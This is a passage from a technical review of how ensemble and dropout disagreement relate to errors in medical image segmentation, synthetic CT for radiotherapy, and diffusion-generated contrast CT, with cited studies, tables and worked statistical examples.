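| Predicted lesions (IoU) | Share of predicted lesions that are real | 90.6 | 94.1 | 96.5 |
| Patients (IoU) | Average Dice | 78.0 | 82.7 | 83.6 |

Ranking voxels or patients by disagreement achieved about 85% of the possible gain over a random order. Ranking lesions by disagreement achieved about 59%, and averaging entropy over each lesion did equally well. The lesion score covers only false detections, because missed lesions have no predicted outline.

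Averaging entropy over the whole brain gave a patient-level area of 75.0, which is worse than a random order. Brains with higher average entropy tended to have better outlines (the correlation between entropy and Dice was 0.56). Patients with more lesion tissue had more uncertain edges, which raised the average, but they also had higher Dice scores. A clinic that used this average to choose scans for review would tend to review those with the best outlines first. Molchanova and colleagues note that an earlier study did not find this reversal for brain structures, which differ little in size between people.

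The patient-level IoU measure correlated with Dice at -0.84 in the Ljubljana and Lausanne scans and -0.87 in the Basel scans. In one case, it was high because the skull had not been removed before segmentation. But the measure was also higher in patients with little lesion tissue, and the correlations are not adjusted for lesion volume, which probably accounts for some of their strength.

### Ranking scans from several collections

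Zenk and colleagues compared methods on five public collections of 3D scans and a simplified 2D brain tumour dataset. Most of the test sets included a distribution shift that a hospital might encounter.

| 3D collection | Training scans | Test scans | Difference in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, MRI | 235 | 100 | More low-grade tumours |
| Heart, MRI | 190 | 450 | Three other scanner makers |
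| Prostate, MRI | 26 | 92 | Other institutions |
| Covid-19 lung lesions, CT | 160 | 109 | Other institutions |
| Kidney tumour, CT | 367 | 122 | None |

Each method's score is the area under its risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of scans that remain after rejecting the most doubtful ones, and risk is the average Dice error, $1-\mathrm{Dice}$, of those that remain. Take four scans with errors of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60. If a method rejects the worst scans first, the risk falls from 0.24 with all four scans to 0.12 with three, 0.075 with two and 0.05 with one. The area is the average of these four values, 0.12. If the method ranks the scan with an error of 0.60 as the most trustworthy but orders the other three correctly, the area is 0.35. A random order gives 0.24 on average.

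Pairwise Dice between five ensemble members was the best method overall and often came close to a perfect ranking. Monte Carlo dropout with pairwise Dice was a close second. The common baseline, a single network's average entropy, was clearly better than random only for the heart and the prostate. For Covid-19 lesions and kidney tumours, replacing it with the ensemble and pairwise Dice reduced the area by more than 0.1 in some cases. Part of that gain comes from better outlines, since the area also falls when the ensemble segments more accurately.

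The alternatives were less consistent. Leaving out a band four voxels wide at the boundary, or using only the least confident patch of the image, improved slightly on the plain mean. Models that learned to predict the Dice score from features of the uncertainty map helped on most collections but failed badly on the prostate collection, which had few training scans. A network that predicted Dice directly from the image and outline often ranked third but did worse on the prostate and Covid-19 scans.

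Pairwise Dice might have an unfair advantage when the error is also defined by Dice, since both depend on size. Zenk and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with an error based on the distance between surfaces, and the ranking of methods hardly changed. Pairwise Dice is therefore unlikely to have won only because the error was defined by Dice.

Even when disagreement ranked scans well overall, it could miss errors that all the members shared. In one kidney scan, the ensemble outlined masses beyond the kidneys and an extra kidney. The members agreed on the wrong region, so pairwise Dice was high and the scan would have passed. Some prostate scans included a coil placed in the rectum, which the networks had never seen in training. The members' outlines failed catastrophically on these scans but in different ways, so the failures were often detectable.

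Pairwise Dice is not an estimate of the true Dice score either. The two differed substantially for a Covid-19 scan, perhaps because experts at the new institution outlined lesions by different rules. A clinic would have to set its warning threshold using scans with reference outlines, because a pairwise Dice of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a true Dice score of 0.9.

Evidence from throat cancer also favours comparing outlines. *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification and segmentation for oropharyngeal cancer use-case* (Sahlsten, Jaskari and colleagues, 2024) tested how well different summaries of uncertainty separated accurate tumour outlines from inaccurate ones. With a deep ensemble, volume variation scored 86.6%, and pairwise Dice was slightly worse. Three summaries based on entropy scored between 37.3% and 65.6%.

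If only an uncertainty map is available, other ways of summarising it work better than the plain mean. Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026), in *Better than Average*, compared summary methods on medical images, street scenes and photographs of crops, mainly with uncertainty maps from Monte Carlo dropout. The mean ranked last at finding poor segmentations. The best rule used the size of the predicted object. If the network labels 3% of the image as tumour, the rule averages the most uncertain 3% of pixels, wherever they are.

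### Unfamiliar scans and wrong outlines

Networks often draw worse outlines on scans that differ from their training data, so it would be useful if disagreement rose on those scans. Van Lente, Pluim and colleagues (2026) observed such a rise with Monte Carlo dropout in *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*. They trained a 2D network to outline the prostate, bladder and rectum on MRI scans of patients in treatment at a hospital in Uppsala. The unfamiliar scans came from 10 healthy volunteers and used a different MRI sequence, which gives tissues a different contrast.

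The researchers ran the network 50 times on each scan and averaged the mutual information over the scan. This average separated the volunteers' scans from the 65 test scans of 10 patients without a single overlap. The outlines were also worse on the volunteers' scans:

| Structure | Average Dice, patients (standard deviation) | Average Dice, volunteers (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 0.86 (0.04) | 0.65 (0.16) |
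| Bladder | 0.95 (0.02) | 0.78 (0.14) |
| Rectum | 0.87 (0.04) | 0.64 (0.13) |

Perfect separation of the two groups doesn't show that disagreement can detect errors. The standard deviations show that the quality of the volunteers' outlines varied widely, so a warning on all ten scans doesn't tell a clinician which outlines need redrawing. Van Lente and colleagues don't report whether the volunteers with higher mutual information had worse outlines. The separation also has limited value because a scan's file normally records the sequence, which software could check without running a network. The volunteers differed from the patients in both health and scan type, so the test can't show which difference raised the uncertainty.

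Van Lente and colleagues also report that uncertainty was related to Dice, but they compared groups of pixels within the patients' scans. They flagged pixels where the entropy term for a structure, $-p\ln p$, exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 0.36, the Dice score was 0.01 to 0.06 among flagged pixels and 0.87 to 0.96 among the others. The formula explains much of this gap. The term exceeds 0.36 only when the structure's probability is between about 0.30 and 0.45, where another label usually has a higher probability. Almost no flagged pixel can therefore be a true positive, so the Dice score among them must be close to zero.

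Zenk and colleagues tested whether methods that detect unfamiliar scans well also detect failures well. One method measured how far a scan's internal representation in the network lay from those of the training scans. It was the best at identifying unfamiliar scans on most collections, but not among the best at identifying poor outlines. At a new hospital, every scan is unfamiliar in some sense, but many outlines may still be good. The network can also fail on scans from the original hospital, as the kidney collection shows.

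Guarino and colleagues found the opposite mismatch on slides of colon tissue. A score that combined several summaries had trouble distinguishing slides from a new medical centre but was good at finding slides with large errors. They also found that the plain mean was close to chance at detecting unfamiliar images in six of ten tests. The mean did well when the unfamiliar scans showed malignant lung nodules, partly because these were larger than the nodules in the training data and so had more uncertain pixels.

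### When pooling hospitals inflates the correlation

A correlation calculated across several hospitals can be strong even if the score can't rank scans within any one of them. Here is an invented example with three scans from each of two hospitals.

| | Uncertainty | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.12, 0.08, 0.10 |
| Hospital B | 7, 8, 9 | 0.52, 0.48, 0.50 |

The Spearman correlation between uncertainty and error is -0.5 within each hospital but 0.66 across all six scans. The pooled correlation is high only because hospital B has both higher uncertainty and larger errors. Staff at hospital B who reviewed the most uncertain scans first would do no better than chance, and possibly worse.

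Kieslich, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning for dose-averaged linear energy transfer estimation*, provide a real example from proton radiotherapy. Their networks use the planned dose to predict maps of linear energy transfer, the energy that protons deposit per unit of distance in tissue. Protons with a higher energy transfer can do more biological damage at the same dose. Detailed simulations can calculate linear energy transfer, but they need technical information about the treatment machine that is often unavailable for past patients. The predicted maps are neither segmentations nor synthetic images, but the statistical problem is the same.

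The patients were treated with either pencil-beam scanning, in which a narrow beam sweeps across the target, or double scattering, in which hardware spreads and shapes the beam. The researchers trained one network on each technique and a third on both, using plans from Dresden. They tested all three on other plans from Dresden and on scanning plans from Essen. The network trained only on scanning had an average error of 0.07 keV/μm on the Dresden scanning plans and 0.53 keV/μm on the Dresden double-scattering plans.

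One of Kieslich and colleagues' uncertainty measures was latent distance, the distance from a plan to its 25 nearest training plans in the network's internal representation. Its correlation with the error was between 0.08 and 0.30 within individual cohorts, but rose to between 0.52 and 0.81 when they pooled all the plans. For the network trained on scanning, it was at most 0.22 within any cohort but 0.81 overall. Latent distance could identify plans that used the wrong technique, but it was only weakly related to the size of the error among plans of the same kind.

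Their other measure was the variance of five networks, each trained on a different part of the data. They took the median variance over the region that received a relevant dose. Its correlations with the error were higher:

| Networks trained on | Dresden, same technique | Dresden, other technique | Essen, scanning | All test plans pooled | Pooled with training plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double scattering | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
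| Scanning | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.64 (scattering), 0.90 (scanning) | – | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Ensemble variance was therefore useful within cohorts as well as between them. But it ranked errors less well on unfamiliar plans, and worst when the double-scattering networks predicted scanning plans. In the multiple sclerosis results, by contrast, disagreement ranked patients from other hospitals about as well as familiar ones. Pooling cohorts doesn't always raise the correlation. For the networks trained on both techniques, the correlation across all test plans was lower than in any single cohort.

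Adding the training plans raised every pooled correlation. A network usually has small errors on plans it was trained on, and each training plan was used to train most members of this ensemble, so the members also tended to agree on those plans. A clinic will use the network only on new patients, so the correlations without training plans are more relevant.

Differences between cohorts can still help a hospital decide whether to use a model at all. Kieslich and colleagues applied their networks to 96 double-scattering plans from Boston, for which no simulations existed. The double-scattering networks disagreed less on these plans than on the scanning plans, where their average error was 0.54 keV/μm, so the researchers concluded that their average error in Boston was lower. This assumes that less disagreement also means less error at a hospital where no one has checked. Even if the conclusion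 is correct, it applies only to the average, and some of the 96 plans could have much larger errors.

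## Does disagreement track intensity errors in synthetic CT?

A physician can check an outline by laying it over the scan, but can't tell by eye whether a patch of muscle that measures 80 HU in a synthetic CT should have measured 50. In *How to fix a synthetic CT*, Romeo, Raggio and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason clinics need an automatic check.

Besides MRI-only planning, hospitals use synthetic CTs in adaptive radiotherapy, where staff adjust the plan to the patient's anatomy on the day of treatment. Cone-beam CT intensities are too unreliable for dose calculation, so a network first converts the scan into a synthetic CT.

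### How an intensity error becomes a dose error

A consistent error of 30 to 50 HU in soft tissue changes the calculated dose by roughly 1 to 3%, according to *Conditional Diffusion Models for CT Image Synthesis from CBCT* (Altalib, Li and Perelli, 2026). The paper also states that an error in one direction over several centimetres can do more harm than errors of similar size that vary randomly from voxel to voxel.

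The direction of the error matters most with protons. A photon beam passes right through the patient and weakens gradually, but protons stop inside the body and deposit much of their dose just before they stop. The planning software uses the CT to calculate where that will be. Let $s_i$ be the true stopping power of voxel $i$ (how strongly it slows protons compared with water), $\hat s_i$ the value taken from the synthetic CT, and $\Delta x$ the length of a voxel along the beam. The error in the predicted range is about

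$$\Delta R\approx-\sum_i(\hat s_i-s_i)\,\Delta x .$$

In soft tissue, 10 HU corresponds to about 1% of stopping power. If the synthetic CT is 10 HU too high along 20 cm of tissue, the protons will travel about 2 mm further than planned. If the errors are instead random and independent in each 1 mm voxel, with a standard deviation of 10 HU, they largely cancel and the range error is only about 0.14 mm. If the network fills a 1 cm air pocket with soft tissue, the beam overshoots by about 1 cm.

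The largest errors tend to occur in bone and air, which both look dark on most MRI scans although they are at opposite ends of the CT scale. Tian and Lühr (2023), in *Proton range uncertainty caused by synthetic computed tomography generated with deep learning*, trained a network on the pelvic scans of ten patients and tested it on five others. The average error was 33 HU in soft tissue, 191 HU in bone and 503 HU in air cavities. In the cavities, the synthetic CT was too dense by 494 HU on average, so nearly all of the error was in one direction. Rogowski and colleagues also found that the remaining errors in SynthRAD2025 were concentrated where tissue meets air or bone. Boussot, Hémon and colleagues (2026), in *TotalSynth*, list metal artefacts among the unsolved problems of their own networks.

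### Disagreement averaged over a scan

Van Harten, Wolterink and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of a true ensemble in *Automatic Online Quality Control of Synthetic CTs*. They trained three networks on brain MRIs from 30 patients, each on slices cut in a different direction. The output at each voxel was the median of the three predictions, and the uncertainty was the largest difference between any two. For example, if the networks predict 250, 300 and 420 HU, the output is 300 HU and the uncertainty is 170 HU. They averaged the uncertainty over the head.

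| Test scans | Number | Average disagreement (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Same type as the training scans | 20 | 135 HU (8) |
| Same scanner, with contrast agent | 20 | 144 HU (10) |
| Healthy volunteers, another scanner and sequence | 34 | 202 HU (14) |

A single threshold separated all 34 volunteer scans from scans of the type used in training. But the volunteers had no real CT scans, so the researchers couldn't check whether the volunteers' synthetic CTs were worse.

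In the other two groups, which did have CTs, scans with more disagreement also had a larger mean absolute error. Hémon, Cubero and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling dose uncertainty in cone-beam computed tomography*, later cited a correlation of 0.64 from this study for unfamiliar scans, which must be those with contrast agent. With only 20 scans, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.28 to 0.84. The correlation also held among scans of the training type, so disagreement did more than identify unfamiliar scans. Van Harten and colleagues acknowledge that an average over the head ignores where the errors are, and that errors outside the irradiated region may not matter.

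In a later study, *Evaluation of model uncertainty in AI-based synthetic CT generation from CBCT*, Quintero, Cerviño and colleagues used cone-beam CTs from 65 patients with abdominal tumours. They trained each of two networks ten times and took the standard deviation of the ten outputs at each voxel. For a third network, they made 100 predictions, each with random connections switched off.

They compared uncertainty with the gamma index, a measure of the mismatch between the doses calculated on the synthetic and real CTs. The Spearman correlation was 0.84 for uncertainty over the whole synthetic CT but only 0.01 for uncertainty within the target. (This reading assumes that a higher index means a worse match. If they used the share of matching points instead, the positive correlation would point the wrong way.)

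A weak result for the target is plausible because the beams cross a lot of other tissue before reaching it. *Determination of acceptable Hounsfield units uncertainties via a sensitivity analysis*, a study of prostate radiotherapy, introduced controlled errors into CT scans and measured the change in dose where the beams meet. Errors in the bladder, right beside the target, had the least influence, but errors in other soft tissue could change the dose significantly.

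The correlation of 0.84 should also be treated with caution. The test group was only 10% of the patients, or six or seven people, and a correlation of 0.84 in a sample that small can't reach the reported significance level (p < 0.001). Quintero and colleagues must have pooled results from several models or included other patients, and pooling can inflate a correlation, as in the proton energy-transfer results.

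### Correlations at the level of voxels

Neither of these ensemble studies reported how well disagreement matched intensity error at each voxel. The best-known figures for this comparison come from single networks.

In *Feasibility of Monte Carlo dropout-based uncertainty maps* (2024), Galapon, Thummerer and colleagues trained two kinds of network on 101 pairs of MRI and CT scans. They ran each network ten times with dropout and used the variance across runs as the uncertainty map. Hémon and colleagues trained a network on cone-beam CTs of the head and neck from 54 patients and tested it on 26. They combined 50 dropout predictions with the network's estimate of the noise at each voxel to make one uncertainty map.

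At the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, Li, Bellotti and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-aware MR-based CT synthesis for robust proton therapy planning of brain tumour*, trained a network to output an intensity $\mu$ and an expected error $b$ at each voxel. During training, it minimised

$$\log b+\frac{|y-\mu|}{b},$$

where $y$ is the intensity on the real CT. For a given kind of voxel, this is smallest when $b$ equals the average absolute error. Such a network can therefore learn to expect errors that every member of an ensemble would make, provided they also occur in its training data. The team trained eight networks for cross-validation, but only one processed each patient, so this was not an ensemble.

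| Study | Source of uncertainty | Compared with | Correlation taken over | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galapon and colleagues | Dropout, 10 predictions | Intensity error | Points of the error map | 0.92 |
| Same | Same | Proton range error | Points of a map projected along the beam | 0.62–0.66 |
| Same | Same | Dose error | Voxels in the beams' paths | 0.65–0.67 |
| Hémon and colleagues | Dropout, 50 predictions, plus estimated noise | Intensity error | Voxels within each patient | 0.65–0.72 |
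| Li and colleagues | Error predicted by the network itself | Intensity error | Voxels within each patient | 0.62 |

Hémon and colleagues tested three patients from hospitals that had supplied no training data. The correlations were 0.60 to 0.68, only slightly lower than at their own hospital. They describe their results as consistent with earlier results of 0.45 to 0.81, but that comparison includes the 0.64 from van Harten and colleagues, which measures how well disagreement ranks whole scans and can't be compared with a correlation over voxels.

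Even a perfect map of expected error would not correlate perfectly with the actual errors. A voxel with an expected error of 100 HU may happen to be off by only 5 HU. Li and Hémon's teams both assumed that errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. If that is right, and $b$ has mean $m$ and variance $V$ over the voxels, a perfect map has a correlation of

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{V}{2V+m^2}},$$

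which is always below 0.71. Correlations of 0.62 to 0.72 are therefore about as high as one could expect.

These correlations may also be less informative than they look. Li and colleagues' average error was 36 HU in soft tissue, 222 HU in bone and 81 HU overall, which implies that about 24% of the voxels were bone if air is ignored. A map with only two shades, one for bone and one for soft tissue, would have a correlation of 0.57 by the same formula. This rough calculation assumes that the expected error is uniform within each tissue, but it shows that much of a correlation near 0.6 can arise because bone is harder to synthesise. Reviewers already know that bone is harder, so they need a map that shows which parts of the bone are wrong.

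The 0.92 is well above the ceiling, and projecting the maps along the beam direction before comparing them may explain why. *QA of deep learning-based synthetic CTs for adaptive proton therapy* (Galapon, Thummerer and colleagues, 2023), a pilot study on three patients, projected both the uncertainty and the intensity error this way and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.92. Projection can strengthen the correlation because it averages out much of the random variation between voxels, and because thick parts of the body can accumulate more uncertainty and more error than thin parts. However, the 2024 study describes projecting the maps only for range and for water-equivalent thickness (the depth of water that would slow the beam as much as the tissue does), so the 0.92 may have another cause, such as errors that don't follow a Laplace distribution.

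### A narrow spread around the wrong range

The spread of the outputs can't reveal an error they all share. Tian and Lühr showed how large such errors can be in a proton beam. They made 50 dropout versions of each test patient's synthetic CT and simulated an 11 × 11 grid of narrow proton beams entering from the patient's right side. They compared the proton range on the real CT with the range on the average synthetic CT, and calculated how much the range varied between the 50 versions.

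The standard deviation of the range was below 0.2 mm for every beam, but the median absolute error was 1.5 mm, and the error exceeded 5 mm for 4.5% of the beams. The spread was also distributed evenly over the grid, so it did not indicate which beams were wrong.

The range varied so little partly because random differences cancel along the beam. In most of the soft tissue, the 50 versions differed by less than 10 HU, which would change the range by only a fraction of a millimetre if the differences were independent. The error from a missed air cavity doesn't cancel this way. In one example, the synthetic CT showed tissue where the CT had air, so the predicted range was too short. In another, the densest bone had too low an intensity.

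Tian and Lühr also report a correlation of only -0.03 between the range error and the average uncertainty along the beam. This is weak evidence against the 0.62 to 0.66 that Galapon and colleagues found, because the range errors were signed. A correlation with signed errors can't show whether uncertain paths have larger range errors. Suppose two beams have an uncertainty of 1 and range errors of +1 and -1 mm, and two others have an uncertainty of 3 and errors of +3 and -3 mm. The uncertainty matches the size of every error, yet its correlation with the signed errors is zero.

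The sign of the intensity error is useful for predicting the range error, which had a correlation of -0.78 with the average signed intensity error along the beam, but only -0.04 with the average squared error. A clinic could not tell from even a perfect map of squared errors whether the beam will stop too early or too late.

These results come from five patients and used dropout rather than separately trained networks. Separately trained networks might produce a wider range of predictions, but if they were all trained on the same ten patients, they could easily miss the same air cavities.

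### When the reference CT is out of place

Even a small misalignment between the reference CT and the MRI can produce a large apparent error. Suppose a network places the surface of a bone where the MRI shows it, but the CT is shifted by 2 mm. Along that surface, the synthetic CT might have bone at 900 HU where the reference CT has muscle at 50 HU. The measured error there would be 850 HU, although the network made no mistake.

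In a study by Li and colleagues, patients bit on a block during the CT but usually not during the MRI, so the anatomy differed between the scans. Measured against the original CT, the synthetic CT had an average error of 118 HU. Warping the original CT to fit the synthetic one removed almost a third of this apparent error, reducing it to 81 HU. The lower figure may understate the error, because warping the reference can also hide real mistakes in the position of a structure.

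Misalignment affects training as well as testing. Quintero and colleagues trained their networks once on CTs that they had only shifted and rotated, and once on CTs that they had also warped. The average error was 50.9 HU without warping and 40.9 HU with it. They aligned the test CTs the same way as the training CTs, so part of the improvement may come from a better-fitting reference.

Gas is a particular problem because it moves between scans, so the CT may show a bubble that the MRI doesn't. Tian and Lühr thought mismatch between the scans was the most important cause of error in their study, so some of their large range errors probably involve no failure by the network. *Dosimetric evaluation of synthetic CT generated with GANs for MRI‐only proton therapy* describes an earlier workaround, in which researchers inserted the CT's air cavities into the synthetic CT by hand to reduce these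 differences.

Misalignment can make an uncertainty map look either worse or better than it is. A moved gas bubble produces a large apparent error where the network's low uncertainty may have been justified, which lowers the correlation. But misaligned training scans can increase uncertainty at the skin and the edges of bones, where misaligned test scans produce apparent errors. Tian and Lühr found the widest spread, about 200 HU, at the body's surface and suspected misalignment was the cause. A high correlation there may partly reflect alignment problems shared by the training and test scans.

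### TotalSynth's variance map

In September 2026, Boussot and colleagues released TotalSynth, a set of networks for computing whole-body CTs from MRI or cone-beam CT. It averages the outputs of five networks trained on different parts of the data, each applied to the original and mirrored images. Users can view the variance of these outputs as an uncertainty map beside the synthetic CT. Boussot and colleagues call this variance a lower bound on the total uncertainty.

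To limit misalignment, they inspected how each CT had been warped to fit the MRI or cone-beam CT and left out 350 of 1,800 public scan pairs, either for poor alignment or because the two scans differed too much. They did not report how well the variance matches the error, either by voxel or by scan. But they gave both averages for each body region, on scans that none of the five networks had trained on:

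| Region | Error, from MRI (HU) | Variance, from MRI (HU²) | Error, from cone-beam CT (HU) | Variance, from cone-beam CT (HU²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvis | 48 | 2,349 | 35 | 949 |
| Brain | 80 | 3,402 | 39 | 879 |
| Abdomen | 60 | 1,544 | 57.2 | 731 |
| Thorax | 58 | 752 | 57.3 | 794 |
| Head and neck | 81 | 1,309 | 68 | 661 |

Across the five regions, the Spearman correlation between error and variance is 0 for MRI and -0.9 for cone-beam CT, where the region with the largest error had the least disagreement. Regional averages can't show whether the map is higher where the errors are within a scan, but they rule out a single warning threshold for the whole body. A threshold on average variance that flagged half of the pelvic scans would flag few of the head-and-neck scans, even though those are less accurate.

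On scans from an outside collection, the average error was higher than on the main MRI test set (101 HU against 67 HU), but the average variance was lower (1,546 against 1,822). Within the collection, variance did follow error. Each scan provided two images with different contrast, and the type with larger errors had more than twice the variance of the other. After the researchers trained the networks further on 45 people from the collection, the error on the remaining 15 fell to 62 HU and the variance to 303. The error for the abdomen was similar, at 60 HU, but the variance there was five times as high, so a clinic would also have to reset its threshold after retraining.

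### Predicting the error directly

Romeo and colleagues argue that estimates of a network's uncertainty can mislead because the network may be confident and wrong. They trained a second network to predict the signed difference between the synthetic CT and the real one at each voxel. They tested it on each of 15 patients with brain tumours after training it on the other 14. Clinicians could view the predicted errors as a map, or software could subtract them from the synthetic CT.

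A signed error prediction is clearly more useful than an unsigned one for protons, because their range depends on the sum of the signed errors along the beam. But if the MRI showed that a synthetic CT voxel was 100 HU too high, a well-trained synthesis network should already have used that information. A second network can correct systematic errors left by the first, such as giving dense bone HU values that are too low. It can't determine the direction of an error when the MRI is ambiguous, although it could still learn that a large error is likely there.

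### Carrying uncertainty through to dose

A clinic ultimately needs to know how much the dose might change. Altalib and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of diffusion models for cone-beam CT, and none calculated how uncertainty in the synthetic image affects the dose. Researchers using other kinds of network have done this in two ways.

Hémon and colleagues generated 50 plausible synthetic CTs for each of six patients by adding random noise to the dropout predictions, scaled to the network's noise estimate. They recalculated the photon dose on all 50 and drew a band of three standard deviations on either side of the dose curve for each organ and target. The curve from the real CT stayed inside the band for five patients but left it in the high-dose regions for the sixth. A band that wide should contain almost every curve if the uncertainty is right, so one failure in six is a warning, although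 six patients are too few to estimate the failure rate. Using 25 synthetic CTs per patient gave nearly the same result as using 50, which matters because the dose calculations were very slow.

Li and colleagues used uncertainty to design the proton plan itself. Planners usually make a plan robust by requiring it to work even if all stopping powers are 3% too high or too low. Li's team instead required it to work on three synthetic CTs: the predicted one, one with every voxel raised by its expected error, and one with every voxel lowered by it. They then recalculated each plan on the real CT and compared the dose that at least 95% of the target would receive. It differed from the planned value by 1.10% on average, compared with 1.64% for the usual 3% method and 2.08% for plans with no allowance for error. (The paper's results section gives 0.66%, 1.32% and 1.65%, in the same order.)

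The two approaches make very different assumptions about how errors in neighbouring voxels are related. Suppose the expected error is 35 HU along 20 cm of soft tissue. Raising or lowering every voxel together, as Li and colleagues did, moves the proton range by about 7 mm. Noise of the same size, drawn independently for each 1 mm voxel, moves it by less than 1 mm. The correlation between real errors is probably between these two extremes, and a map of uncertainty at each voxel doesn't show how strong it is.

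An ensemble can avoid this problem if the clinic calculates the dose separately on each member's synthetic CT, because the errors then keep their natural pattern along the beam. This method would still miss errors that all the members share.

The synthetic CT is also only one source of uncertainty in adaptive treatment. To add up the dose from many sessions, software must match each day's anatomy to the original scan, and it can match the wrong points. Hémon, Lebret and colleagues (2026), in *An Uncertainty Estimation Framework for Dose Accumulation in Adaptive Radiotherapy*, estimated the uncertainty in this matching for nine patients with cervical cancer by repeating it with eight different networks. The spread of the results had an average correlation of 0.63 with the matching error for the tumour target and 0.66 for the bladder. They carried this spread through to the total dose but left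 out the uncertainty of the daily CT-like images. They noted that no framework yet combined the uncertainties from synthesis, outlining, matching and dose accumulation.

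## Does disagreement reveal wrong anatomy in realistic synthetic images?

A synthetic image can have a small average intensity error and still show a lesion the patient doesn't have, or omit one the patient has. In a scan with 1,400 cm³ of brain, a round lesion with a 10 mm radius fills 4.2 cm³. If the lesion is 40 HU brighter than its surroundings and the network leaves it out, the mean absolute error over the brain rises by only about 0.12 HU. An image that is 5 HU too bright everywhere has a much larger error, although its anatomy is correct.

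The missing lesion would hardly change a photon dose calculation, but a doctor reading the image for diagnosis could overlook a haemorrhage. Researchers also synthesise images for diagnosis. Many of these imitate scans taken after an injection of contrast agent, which makes blood vessels and many tumours stand out.

### How networks add and remove lesions

Sometimes the input scan doesn't settle whether a lesion is present. Suppose that, among patients whose scans look the same at some spot, a share $q$ have a lesion that raises the intensity there by $c$. If the network raises the intensity by $x$, somewhere between 0 and $c$, its expected absolute error is

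$$q(c-x)+(1-q)x=qc+(1-2q)x .$$

When $q$ is below one half, the error is smallest at $x=0$, so a network trained to minimise absolute error should leave the lesion out even in patients who have it. With squared error, the best choice is $x=qc$, so if $q$ is 0.2, the lesion should appear at a fifth of its true contrast. In both cases, well-trained ensemble members should converge on the same answer, so their variance would be low even where the anatomy is wrong.

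A diffusion model, by contrast, starts from random noise and removes it in steps, so each run can produce a different realistic image. If the model has learned the right probabilities, a fraction $q$ of the runs show the lesion at full contrast $c$ and the rest show none. The variance across many runs is then $q(1-q)c^2$, which is high where the lesion is uncertain. A few runs may still agree by chance. Three runs all omit the lesion 51% of the time if $q$ is 0.2, and 86% if it is 0.05.

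Training can also make a network omit a lesion that the input shows. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, converted one type of brain MRI into another using networks that learn to imitate a collection of target images. A second network learns to distinguish the imitations from real images. If no target image contains a tumour, the second network can identify an imitation by its tumour, so the first network learns to erase tumours. When every target image contained a tumour, the first network added tumours to healthy brains.

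Cohen and colleagues trained 33 networks, using three training methods and eleven proportions of tumour images. The effect was strongest when the input and target images came from different patients. Networks trained only on pixel error were the least affected, and failed mainly when their training images contained no tumours. The study didn't test ensembles, but training every member on the same tumour-free collection would push them all towards erasing tumours.

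### Contrast CT of the aorta

*Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (Ou, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether uncertainty reveals wrong anatomy. Its diffusion model generates contrast CT of the abdominal aorta from CT taken without contrast, and also outlines the lumen, the channel blood flows through. A pixel near the aorta counted as wrong if this outline disagreed with the reference at that pixel, regardless of the pixel's intensity.

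This test works only if the model's outline matches the vessel in the synthetic image. To check, the researchers ran three separately trained segmentation networks on the synthetic images. The average Dice score between each network's outline and the model's was 0.95.

They trained on scans from Oxford and tested on 1,316 slices from 20 other patients. All six methods mapped uncertainty as variance in the synthetic image, but each produced that variance differently. The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong pixels from correct ones, and the Spearman correlation between average uncertainty and the share of wrong pixels over small regions of the aorta.

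| Method | Source of the variation | Pixel AUROC | Regional correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Random units switched off, 400 runs | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| HyperDiff | 20 sets of weights generated by another network, 20 runs each | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Repeated sampling | 400 different starting noises | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Altered inputs | 400 rotated, rescaled or recropped copies | 0.79 | 0.56 |
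| Ensemble | 4 separately trained models, 100 runs each | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| BayesDiff | Estimated uncertainty in the last layer's weights | 0.49 | -0.24 |

The ensemble did better than chance but worse than three methods that needed no extra training. (Dropout needs none if the model was trained with it.) Its low score is surprising because its variance has two parts: the average variance among the runs of each model, and the variance between the models' average images. If the runs started from different noise, the first part measures the same thing as repeated sampling, which scored 0.81 on its own. Adding the differences between models seems to have weakened the signal. For example, the models might have produced slightly different brightness for the blood, which would raise the variance throughout the vessel without moving its edge. Ou and colleagues did not report the two parts separately.

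Misalignment between the two CTs doesn't explain the results either. When the researchers split the slices by how well the CTs lined up, each method's pixel AUROC differed by at most 0.03 between the groups, and the ranking of methods stayed the same.

### Large failures and small ones

For whole slices, disagreement detected failures better when only badly wrong anatomy counted as a failure. When failure meant a Dice score below 0.65, the ensemble, dropout, repeated sampling and altered inputs all had an AUROC above 0.9. The AUROC stayed above 0.8 until the threshold reached about 0.85, and kept falling as the threshold approached 0.9.

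A simple model shows why. Suppose a slice's uncertainty equals its Dice error plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A slice with a Dice score of 0.60 will then have higher uncertainty than one with 0.92 in about 99% of comparisons, but a slice with 0.88 will do so in only 61%. Raising the threshold adds many of these close comparisons.

Discarding the most uncertain slices also showed that uncertainty had limited ability to rank good images. The synthetic images had an average Dice score of about 0.90, which rose only to about 0.93 after discarding the 95% of slices rated most uncertain by HyperDiff, the method that ranked images best. A clinic could use such an uncertainty score to reject badly wrong images, but it would give little assurance about the finer anatomy of the rest.

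The 1,316 slices come from only 20 patients, and neighbouring slices of the same aorta tend to fail together. The AUROC for severe failures could therefore depend on a few patients.

### Other hospitals and stents

Ou and colleagues repeated the slice-level test on 61 patients from Poland, Britain, Greece, Brazil and Belgium. Dropout was the most consistent method, with an AUROC above 0.8 at nearly all failure thresholds and with most ways of averaging the map. Repeated sampling, altered inputs and HyperDiff did somewhat less well. Ou and colleagues don't discuss the ensemble in their account of this test.

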